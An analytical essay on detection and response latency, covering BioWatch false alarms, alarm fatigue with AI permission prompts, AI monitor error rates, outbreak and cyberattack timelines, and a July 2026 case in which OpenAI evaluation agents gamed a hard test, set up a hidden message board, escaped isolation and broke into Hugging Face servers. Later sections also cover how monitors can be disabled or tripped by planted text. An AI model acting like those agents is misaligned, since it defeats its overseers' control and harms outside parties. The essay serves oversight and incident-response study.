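Most detectors produce a number and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. In syndromic surveillance, the number may be a daily count of patients with certain symptoms. Suppose a hospital sees an average of 100 patients a day with flu-like symptoms, with a standard deviation of 10, and the counts follow a bell curve. A biological attack then adds 20 patients on one day.

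| Alarm when the count exceeds | False alarms | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 58 a year | 84% |
| 120 | 8 a year | 50% |
| 130 | 1 every two years | 16% |

At the middle threshold, a single count produces about eight false alarms a year, but a health department often watches many counts. If it tracks eight groups of symptoms at ten hospitals, it gets about 660 false alarms a year, or nearly two a day.

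The department could wait for a second high count before investigating. If the days were independent, this would cut the false alarms to about 15 a year. But it would delay the investigation by a day, and the chance of catching an attack that brought 20 extra patients on both days would fall to 25%. In practice the false alarms would fall by less, because an ordinary wave of flu raises the count for many days in a row.

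Large attacks are easier to catch. If 50 extra patients arrived in one day, the count would exceed even the highest threshold about 98% of the time. Syndromic surveillance is therefore most reliable when an outbreak is big enough that doctors may notice it themselves.

### BioWatch raised 149 alarms and found no attack

BioWatch, the US network of air samplers, shows what a low false positive rate can mean in practice. In 2001, anthrax spores mailed in letters infected 22 people and killed five. The president announced BioWatch in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. It added ten more in 2005.

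GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) describes how BioWatch works. A sampler draws air through a filter for 24 hours. A technician then collects the filter by hand and brings it to a public health laboratory. This can take four hours, and the laboratory work can take another eight. An alarm therefore comes 12 to 36 hours after the sampler catches the organism.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. It runs one test for each of five threats. If a test is positive, staff run several more that look for other stretches of the same organism's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and a local committee of health officials and emergency responders decides with DHS how to respond.

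From 2003 through 2014, laboratories declared 149 of these BioWatch results. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. All came from the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, and a harmless relative of *Francisella* that lives in the environment caused most of them. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were.

BioWatch already had a second check, but the harmless bacteria set that off too. At first, the laboratories used tests from the same CDC collection for both steps. Bacteria that share enough DNA with the pathogen to set off one test may well set off the next, so the second test added less certainty than an independent one would have.

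The false positive rate was nevertheless very low. DHS's *BioWatch* (2026) gives the current volume as 235,000 samples a year. If the volume was similar in the programme's first 12 years, laboratories tested about 2.8 million samples, and roughly one in 19,000 led to a false alarm, about a twentieth of the imaginary AI monitor's rate. The predictive value was still zero because there was no attack to detect.

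### Quieter, but perhaps less sensitive

DHS reduced the alarms by adopting a stricter rule in 2011 for calling a test positive. PCR copies DNA in repeated cycles, up to a limit that the laboratory sets. More cycles can reveal a smaller trace of a dangerous organism, but they also make the reaction more likely to copy something else. A lower limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more real traces, as a higher threshold does in the hospital example.

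The department also improved the tests. It adopted new ones from the Defense Department for the screening step, and in December 2012 it added tests designed to tell dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. Unlike the stricter limit, a test that can tell them apart can reduce false alarms without reducing sensitivity. According to GAO, alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011, 5 in 2012 and none in 2013 or 2014. GAO didn't establish how much of the drop the changes caused, because the yearly number had always varied widely, from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007.

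Nobody could say how much the stricter rule had reduced the system's sensitivity. DHS officials told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had not defined how well it had to perform to do that. Testers can't release live anthrax in a city, so they used killed or harmless organisms and ran tests in sealed chambers, and DHS relied on computer models for the rest. DHS disputed parts of this criticism and said its models did use measured sensitivities. By 2026 DHS described the system as highly sensitive and specific, citing tests by military institutions and national laboratories.

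Improvements like these need constant upkeep. GAO cites a National Academies finding that no permanent solution exists, because bacteria evolve and new relatives keep appearing. Harmless look-alikes also cause false alarms in AI monitors. An agent checking its own company's network for weaknesses behaves much like one breaking in, and each new model or tool brings new behaviour that a monitor may wrongly flag as misconduct.

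### Soldiers and cities

Armed forces have tolerated false alarms from biological detectors for years. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), troops in the Middle East and South Korea put on masks and protective suits when a detector goes off. If the alarm is false, they take them off and go back to work. In a city, the sight of emergency workers in protective suits could itself cause panic. Stephen Reeves, a retired general whose staff developed BioWatch's sampling technique, said of occasional false alarms, "You can't deal with that with the public."

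The soldiers' detectors don't have to be very accurate, because a mask is easy to put on and take off. City officials, by contrast, have to decide whether to hand out antibiotics, close a transport system or tell millions of people that they may have breathed in a deadly organism. That is partly why a BioWatch alarm leads first to an assessment and a national conference call rather than to treatment. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that the false alarms exasperated state and local officials.

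The caution is reasonable after 149 false alarms, but it uses up some of the time the samplers are supposed to save. Officials will also have to distinguish any real alarm from the false ones.

### Why nobody has replaced BioWatch

DHS spent years trying to build a faster version, called Gen-3. It was to be a self-contained unit that automatically analysed the air every four to six hours and sent the results electronically. The department tested candidates in 2010 and 2011, but cancelled the purchase in April 2014 after difficulties in testing and a study that it read as showing too little benefit for the cost.

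Faster analysis would also have made false alarms harder to control. If each test has the same false positive rate, four to six tests a day produce four to six times as many false alarms as one daily test. BioWatch averaged about 12 alarms a year from 2003 through 2014, so with the same rate per test, Gen-3 would have raised 50 to 75 a year.

The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), aimed to combine air sensors with software that looks for anomalies. GAO's *Biodefense* found that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a signal in the same range as a biological weapon. DHS hoped the software would filter these out, but nobody had developed such software for detecting germs in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that DHS later paused BD21 to reassess what it needed.

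The existing BioWatch system had gaps that a count of false alarms would not reveal. The DHS inspector general's 2021 audit, *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch*, found that the system had samplers in only 22 states and tested for only 6 of 14 known biological threats. In 2018 and 2019, power failures and unplugged machines caused 906 missed samples, and vandalism, tampering and theft caused 13 more. A sampler without power raises no false alarms, so an absence of false alarms may mean that the samplers are off.

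The auditors also criticised DHS for ending its routine full-scale exercises in 2018. Earlier exercises had revealed that some laboratories had no backup staff and that some important officials didn't know about the meetings where colleagues declared an alarm. DHS now reports more than 100 exercises and drills a year.

A biodefence commission has called for replacing BioWatch. HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges* reports that the commission considers the system's accuracy questionable and expects that patients arriving at hospitals would reveal an attack before the samplers did. DHS argues that results would probably come before people felt ill, and that doctors might mistake the first symptoms for flu and take days or weeks to recognise the disease. DHS estimates that early warning could cut casualties by a third and deaths by up to half, but no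 attack has tested either side's view.

BioWatch has outlasted the office that ran it. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), by a security commentator, describes how Congress dispersed the office's staff and functions within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). BioWatch is now part of FEMA. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers local agencies funding until July 2031 to run more than 600 samplers. Technicians still collect the filters every day. The programme costs about $89 million a year, and DHS says no proposed upgrade has matched its performance at the same price or less.

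### People stop reading the prompts

Frequent alarms also change how people respond to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each request works like an alarm that is almost always false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

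*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

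This is alarm fatigue, and it can make a sensitive monitor ineffective because false alarms cause reviewers to miss real events. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example sends its 1,000 daily alarms to reviewers who have become as inattentive as those testers. The monitor flags 99% of dangerous sessions, but the reviewers recognise only 5% of those, so together they catch about 5% of dangerous sessions.

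Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they rejected only six commands that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The result calls for some caution because Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code. The experiment compared only responses to dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, because the setting was the same at the beginning.

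### How often AI monitors are wrong

The automated check, called auto mode, works in two stages. An AI model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each potentially risky action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model then reasons about it more carefully. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

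The first stage blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. With the second stage added, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of missed cases rose to 17%. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the agents take a million actions:

| Version | Dangerous actions blocked, out of 100 | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
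| First stage only | 93 | About 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | About 4,000 | 2% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but adds ten missed dangers. Anthropic judged this a good trade-off for everyday programming. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Reading the record more carefully won't always help, because the user may never have made the limits clear.

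Error rates can also vary greatly from test to test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with 128 scenarios, such as deleting old files and restarting services, that varied in how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the AI model, because the system allows routine changes inside a project without checking them. Among the 160 actions that did reach the model, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones.

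The stress test's instructions were often deliberately vague, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. The 0.4% rate from Anthropic's employees may not apply to a hospital or a bank. Later versions may do better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented misconduct. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is much quieter. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or around seven a day, and none at the highest level. A small team can investigate seven alerts a day thoroughly. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the agents, so they can be counted as either false alarms or successful detections.

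OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only misconduct that an employee noticed. OpenAI can't determine the monitor's false positive rate or sensitivity from the number of alerts or the employee reports. To estimate them, it would need to decide which of the 1,000 alerts were real and examine a random sample of runs that raised no alert.

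### Cheap to read, expensive to obey

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the number of false alarms matters less once AI reads them. A thousand alarms a day would exhaust a team of people, but software can examine them in minutes, without lapses from boredom, and pass on only the most serious. Auto mode supports this reply, since its block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted.

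Auto mode works well partly because a false alarm does little harm. When it blocks a harmless action, the agent usually tries another route, which takes one extra attempt. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 checked actions will probably be wrongly blocked about twice. If each wrong block ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. False alarms are more disruptive when they accumulate, because after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person, or shuts down if nobody is there.

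How sure someone needs to be before acting on an alarm depends on the cost of stopping wrongly, *C*, and the harm that a correct stop prevents, *H*. If the probability that the alarm is real is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With some invented costs, the required certainty varies widely:

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Certainty needed |
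|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action and let the agent retry | $0.10 | $10,000 | 0.001% |
| End a long session | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| Pause the training of a major model | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Disconnect a data centre that serves hospitals | $50 million | $100 million | 33% |

An alarm from the initial monitor is real 0.1% of the time, which justifies blocking a single action but none of the other three responses. An alarm confirmed by a second, independent check is real about half the time, which justifies all four. Automated triage can therefore make drastic action reasonable, but only if it adds new information or makes different mistakes from the monitor. Reading the same evidence more cheaply doesn't make the alarm more likely to be real, and it doesn't reduce the $50 million.

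If the possible harm is vast, the formula favours stopping even on weak evidence. A company may then accept many wrong stops, as OpenAI does with its rule to pause by default. But a wrong stop can also do vast harm, as with Gruetzemacher's last resort of shutting down the power supply. Doing that by mistake would be unsafe however little effort triage takes.

Attackers can also exploit automatic stops. Someone who learns what sets off a monitor could plant suspicious text where a competitor's agent will read it, halting the competitor's work without breaking into anything. The company running the monitor could raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, but the monitor would then miss more real attacks.

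Responders can avoid some of the disruption from false alarms by starting with a limited precaution. After a weak alarm, they might hold up a single action or suspend the agent's access to the internet while a second check looks at evidence that the first did not use. They would end the session or disconnect other machines only if the second check confirmed the alarm. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to working systems, where even a rare miss can do serious damage. Each additional check also takes time, and any harm that the first step did not contain can grow in the meantime.

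## Whether a response can arrive before the harm is done

How much a harm grows while people are still checking an alarm depends on its doubling time, T, and on the latency, L, which runs from the start of the event until action takes effect. A harm that starts at size H₀ reaches 2H₀ after one doubling time and 4H₀ after two. The latency contains L/T doublings, so

harm when the response takes effect = H₀ × 2^(L/T)

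If cases of a disease double every three days, they double five times, or grow 32-fold, in the 15 days that the 7-1-7 target allows a health authority. If an intruder doubles the number of machines under its control every hour and the company takes 5.5 hours to stop it, that number grows about 45-fold (2^5.5). The intrusion grows more than the disease even though the company acts about 65 times faster than the health authority.

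Both doubling times are assumptions, and small errors in them matter. If the intruder's doubling time is 45 minutes instead of an hour, the same 5.5-hour delay allows 161-fold growth.

By the same formula, if responders can handle a harm up to M times its starting size, they have T × log₂(M) to act. A team that can clean up 100 machines has about 6.6 hours after the first is compromised if the number of compromised machines doubles every hour, but 66 minutes if it doubles every ten minutes.

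Saving an hour has the same effect at any stage, whether it comes from a better monitor or a shorter meeting. It halves the damage in the hourly case and reduces the number of cases in the outbreak by about 1%.

### When the formula fails

Some harms are done in a single action. Once an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, a response can only limit what the stranger does with it.

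Other harms accumulate at a steady rate, so doubling the delay doubles the harm. If a faulty AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people a day, a 10-day delay harms 500 people and a 20-day delay harms 1,000.

Growth also stops when few targets remain. An intruder that starts with one machine and doubles the number it controls every hour would take over a network of 1,000 machines in about ten hours. The company would then lose the same number of machines whether it reacted after 12 hours or 24, although the extra delay may affect what the intruder does with them.

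### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

The best long record of detection times comes from the World Health Organization's public notices of outbreaks. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) used the estimated start dates of 281 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 to measure how long each took to be discovered and communicated to the public. The median was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication.

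*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the record to 347 outbreaks. The median time was 20 days to discovery and still 32 days to public communication. Laboratory confirmation took 36 days, and the WHO's notice took 49. An outbreak that doubled every three days would grow about 100-fold in 20 days and about 1,600-fold in 32.

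Discovery sped up by an average of 5.5% a year over the whole period, but public communication by only 2.5%. In the WHO's Western Pacific region, outbreaks were discovered after a median of five days, but the public heard about them only after 19. In Africa the figures were 27 and 43 days. Kluberg and colleagues point out that an announcement depends partly on whether officials are willing to disclose the outbreak.

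These medians may be too optimistic, because an outbreak that nobody noticed can't appear in the WHO's notices. The researchers also left out deliberate attacks, foodborne outbreaks and isolated cases.

Faster discovery doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Timothy Brewer, who worked on the 2010 study, wrote in a commentary for the medical news site MDedge that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. He added that evidence of any effect on outcomes was lacking.

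Health authorities can sometimes contain an outbreak even when it is reported late. China reported SARS, a severe respiratory disease, to the WHO on 11 February 2003. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November, and the virus went on to infect more than 8,000 people in 29 countries. Health authorities still ended the epidemic within months, largely by isolating patients, who seldom passed on the virus before they were visibly ill.

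The world learned of H1N1 flu much sooner in 2009 but could not contain it. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that more urgent testing of samples from California might have moved the global alert about a week earlier, to 18 April. By then, Easter travellers had carried the virus across Mexico and the United States.

The formula gives the size of the problem when responders start work, but it doesn't show whether their measures will stop the growth. For an epidemic, those measures have to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one.

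### Results against the 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target covers the later stages as well as discovery. In the five-country test by Bochner and colleagues, results varied widely by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target. Health systems took longest over some of the diseases for which they had the best tools. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met the target, and their median time to complete the early response was 31 days.

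Several countries have since tested themselves against the 7-1-7 target. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026) cover Liberia in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, and Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026) cover Cambodia in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*. Lako, Thon and colleagues (2026) cover South Sudan in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers Thailand and has the largest set of events.

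| Country and period | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Early response complete in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| South Sudan, 2013–25 | 18 | 50% | 91% | 56% | 44% |

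The later results are better, but they don't prove that health systems have improved. The five countries chose which events to include, and 61% of Liberia's events were mpox outbreaks. Even in Thailand, half of the events missed at least one part of the target.

The weakest stage also differs by country. Thailand was slowest to notify, Cambodia to detect and Liberia to respond, so an investment that helps one country may do little for another.

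Thailand's figures for its most dangerous diseases, such as plague and Ebola, are more encouraging. The law requires health workers to report these diseases within three hours and officials to investigate within 12. Notification was on time in 95% of these events and response in 99%, but detection was on time in only 71%. Fixed deadlines and prepared teams may remove most of the delay after detection, although the study doesn't isolate their effect.

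Responses to unfamiliar threats tend to take longer. Resolve to Save Lives reports that in Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards.

The target's definitions also leave out part of the delay. An outbreak counts as detected on the day someone first records it, such as in a clinic's paper register, even if no one has recognised it as an outbreak. The early response counts as complete once measures such as vaccination have begun, which may be long before the disease stops spreading. Fifteen days is therefore a low estimate of the time to containment, even for a country that meets every part of the target.

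*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of 83 African outbreaks in 2024. The median was four days to detection, less than a day to notification and one more day to the start of a response. Looser definitions also help to explain these short delays, because the researchers counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility and timed the first response action instead of the last. The one outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, took 18 days to detect.

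Response can also lag behind improvements in detection. At the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, the share of events that staff detected within seven days rose from 16% in 2020 to 41% in 2022. The share in which the agency began a response within seven days of notification rose only from 2% to 12%, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*. These figures cover only the agency, and national governments may have acted sooner in many of these events. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* found a similar gap in data from 12 countries, where health authorities detected and reported vaccine-preventable outbreaks quickly but met the response target in only 39% of them.

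### Slammer and Knight Capital

Software failures can spread faster than any of these stages can be completed. On 25 January 2003, a program called Slammer began copying itself between computers that ran a Microsoft database product. The computer scientist David Moore and colleagues calculated that the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

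At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The real worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the network, but still spread too fast for people to organize a response. Network operators blocked the worm's traffic over the following hours, which helped restore services, but by then Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had published a patch that protected against the worm six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

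On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. In late July, it had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. When the software went into use, old code on the eighth server began sending orders to the stock market without stopping.

Knight's losses grew at a roughly steady rate, so each minute saved would have prevented about the same amount of loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened. The emails were not designed as alarms, and staff did not act on them. During the failure, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses.

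Knight's staff saw the problem and acted within the hour, but their diagnosis was wrong. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders without anyone having to identify the faulty server. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind.

### Intruders that use AI agents

Human intruders have to rest and can work on only a few networks at once, but AI agents are less bound by these limits. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

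The US government has since warned about such attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November and sent to subscribers on 1 December, concerns programs such as ARTEX, which use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers use familiar methods and exploit familiar weaknesses, but they move faster and reach more organisations.

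CISA doesn't give a figure for that speed. One figure comes from the security company HiddenLayer, by way of two news summaries. Breaking Agent's *DHS & CISA sharpen guidance on agentic AI in critical infrastructure* puts attackers' "breakout time", usually the time between entering one machine and moving to another, at under 30 minutes, with some compromises by agents taking seconds. The figure is third-hand and its sample isn't described, so it is weak evidence of the typical case. If it is even roughly right, a company whose staff take an hour to read an alert will often be dealing with more than one compromised machine.

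Responses also take longer when many organisations are attacked at once. If a security firm can contain one intrusion an hour and 30 of its clients are attacked together, the last client waits 30 hours for containment. Plans based on the response time for one incident will underestimate how long a large campaign takes to contain.

CISA's main remedy for delay is to decide in advance who has the authority to act. It wants organisations to rehearse their plans and name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that, the day after the alert, the FBI promoted its own six-step programme, Countershift, which also aims to speed up response and reporting.

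Deciding in advance who has the authority to act can shorten a response considerably. Suppose the 5.5 hours in the earlier example consist of two hours to detect the intrusion, one to recognise it, two to notify managers and get a decision, and half an hour to act. If the engineer on duty already has permission to disconnect the machines, the total falls to 3.5 hours and the growth falls from 45-fold to 11-fold, even without a better monitor.

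### The PHP flaws of October 2026

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, defenders have to install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, leaked before a fix was ready. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a website's server without a password. As Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

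PHP's developers released the repair on 21 October, but Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers, which exist to attract attacks, received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the repair. A second type of attack began two to three hours after the repair. A website that installed the official repair as soon as it was released would still have been four days behind the first attempts.

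Many sites could not install the fix at once. The flaws affected PHP versions going back to 5.4, released in 2012, but OffSeq lists no fix for versions older than 7.4. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions.

The feared mass break-ins had not appeared by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. Arghire described "mass activity" soon after the fix came out, but this may mean attempts rather than successful break-ins. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine IP addresses in 48 hours, and its decoys could not show whether an attack would have worked.

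*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers had still compromised 24 firewalls by 28 October and hit targets in four countries, including a network linked to the US government. A few well-chosen break-ins can do more damage than thousands of random ones, so the absence of mass attacks doesn't show that the harm was slight.

In December Irei asked whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the outcome alone, because rapid repairs and restricted access may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people expected. Comparing websites whose operators acted quickly with similar ones whose operators did not would provide better evidence.

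The longest delay came before any of this. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a review after the event found a small team of maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. Defenders could have repaired the bug during that time without racing anyone, so those two years mattered more than saving a few hours in October.

The PHP case supports both rapid response and prevention. Limiting access gave websites some protection before a fix existed, but the safest time to act was before attackers knew about the flaws.

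### Letting software respond

An automatic response removes the time people need to recognise an incident, find a manager and reach a decision. In the 5.5-hour example, software that disconnects machines as soon as the monitor raises an alarm cuts the latency to the two hours that detection takes. The intrusion then grows fourfold instead of 45-fold. To limit the growth further, the company has to detect the intrusion sooner.

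Automatic responses act just as quickly on false alarms, which usually outnumber real ones when incidents are rare. Knight Capital's engineers also showed that a quick repair can make matters worse if the diagnosis is wrong. The best actions to automate are therefore easy to reverse and safe under several explanations of the alarm. Suspending all of an agent's outgoing connections helps whether the agent has misunderstood its task or an attacker is directing it, whereas restoring an old version of the software helps only if that version is sound.

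A temporary hold gives a person time to decide without letting the harm grow. If a company suspends an agent's connections for ten minutes after each alarm, eight false alarms a day interrupt the agent for a total of 80 minutes. The hold has to continue if no engineer answers, because otherwise an attacker could wait for it to expire.

Automatic pausing works less well where stopping is dangerous. An AI system that manages a hospital's oxygen supply can't pause for ten minutes unless a simpler system takes over. The company has to build and test that substitute beforehand, or leave the decision to a person and accept the delay.

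Attackers may also switch off the monitor first. CISA tells defenders to look for disabled security tools as a sign of an AI-driven intrusion. A company can guard against this by having a separate system halt the agent whenever the monitor stops reporting, but then every ordinary monitor crash will also halt the agent.

### Which AI harms leave time to respond

These cases suggest that AI harms can be roughly divided by how long responders have to act. Nobody has measured doubling times for most AI incidents, so the categories are judgements based on how each harm spreads.

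| Time available | Examples | Response that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | A chatbot gives bad advice to a small share of users; an automated system makes biased decisions | Investigate, then correct or withdraw the system |
| Days | Someone releases a contagious pathogen made with AI's help | Test, trace and isolate patients, using plans and supplies that already exist |
| Hours | An intruder or an escaped agent moves through a network | Let staff on duty disconnect machines without further approval |
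| Seconds or minutes | An agent deletes records, transfers money or sends out secrets; harmful code copies itself | Block the action automatically, or keep the agent from having the necessary access |

A detection-first strategy is most credible for harms that leave weeks to respond, because even a slow organisation can investigate and correct its mistakes in that time. It can also work when there are only days, but the 7-1-7 results suggest that health systems often use up that time. When there are only hours, it depends on authority and shutdown tools that the company arranged beforehand.

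For harms that take seconds, detection has to happen before the action goes through, as when a bank's software checks a payment and refuses it. Such a check can count as either fast detection or prevention, and supporters of either approach would have to build it in advance.

A single incident can also fall into several categories. An agent may take hours to spread through a company's network but only seconds to copy a password file once it reaches one. Responders may therefore stop the spread in time but be too late to prevent the copying.

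A harm may also change category as AI agents get faster. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a fixed delay. If an intruder's doubling time falls from an hour to 30 minutes, a company that takes 5.5 hours to respond faces growth of about 2,000-fold instead of 45-fold.

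## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, from first signal to containment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a routine evaluation escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. This is the best-documented case of people responding to such an escape. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts, with many events timed to the minute.

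OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation instead, intending each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a server that supplies software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet, and looked for information about the test. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

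METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident or handled earlier warnings. OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026 is the main source on those points. All times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

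### Three warnings before the break-in

Agents first used the package server to reach the internet on 26 May. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board on 5 July, about 40 days later.

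The second warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the package server. A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server to pass messages and move through the network. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Tracing the alarm to a hacking test may have made it seem harmless, because an agent told to hack will naturally set off alarms about hacking. The employees needed to know whether the agent was attacking its assigned target or something else.

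The third warning came late on 4 July, when agents overloaded the package server and it became unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known route to administrator access and built a replacement. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

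The new server came online at 01:16 on 6 July and rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but less than two days later, by 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route. Responders had fixed a flaw in the server but had not changed the model. They saw only a compromised server, so they had little reason to look for a cause in the model's training. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing the systems around it, and that the probing had increased as training went on.

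### Eleven and a half days from internet access to the alert

Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Agents first obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

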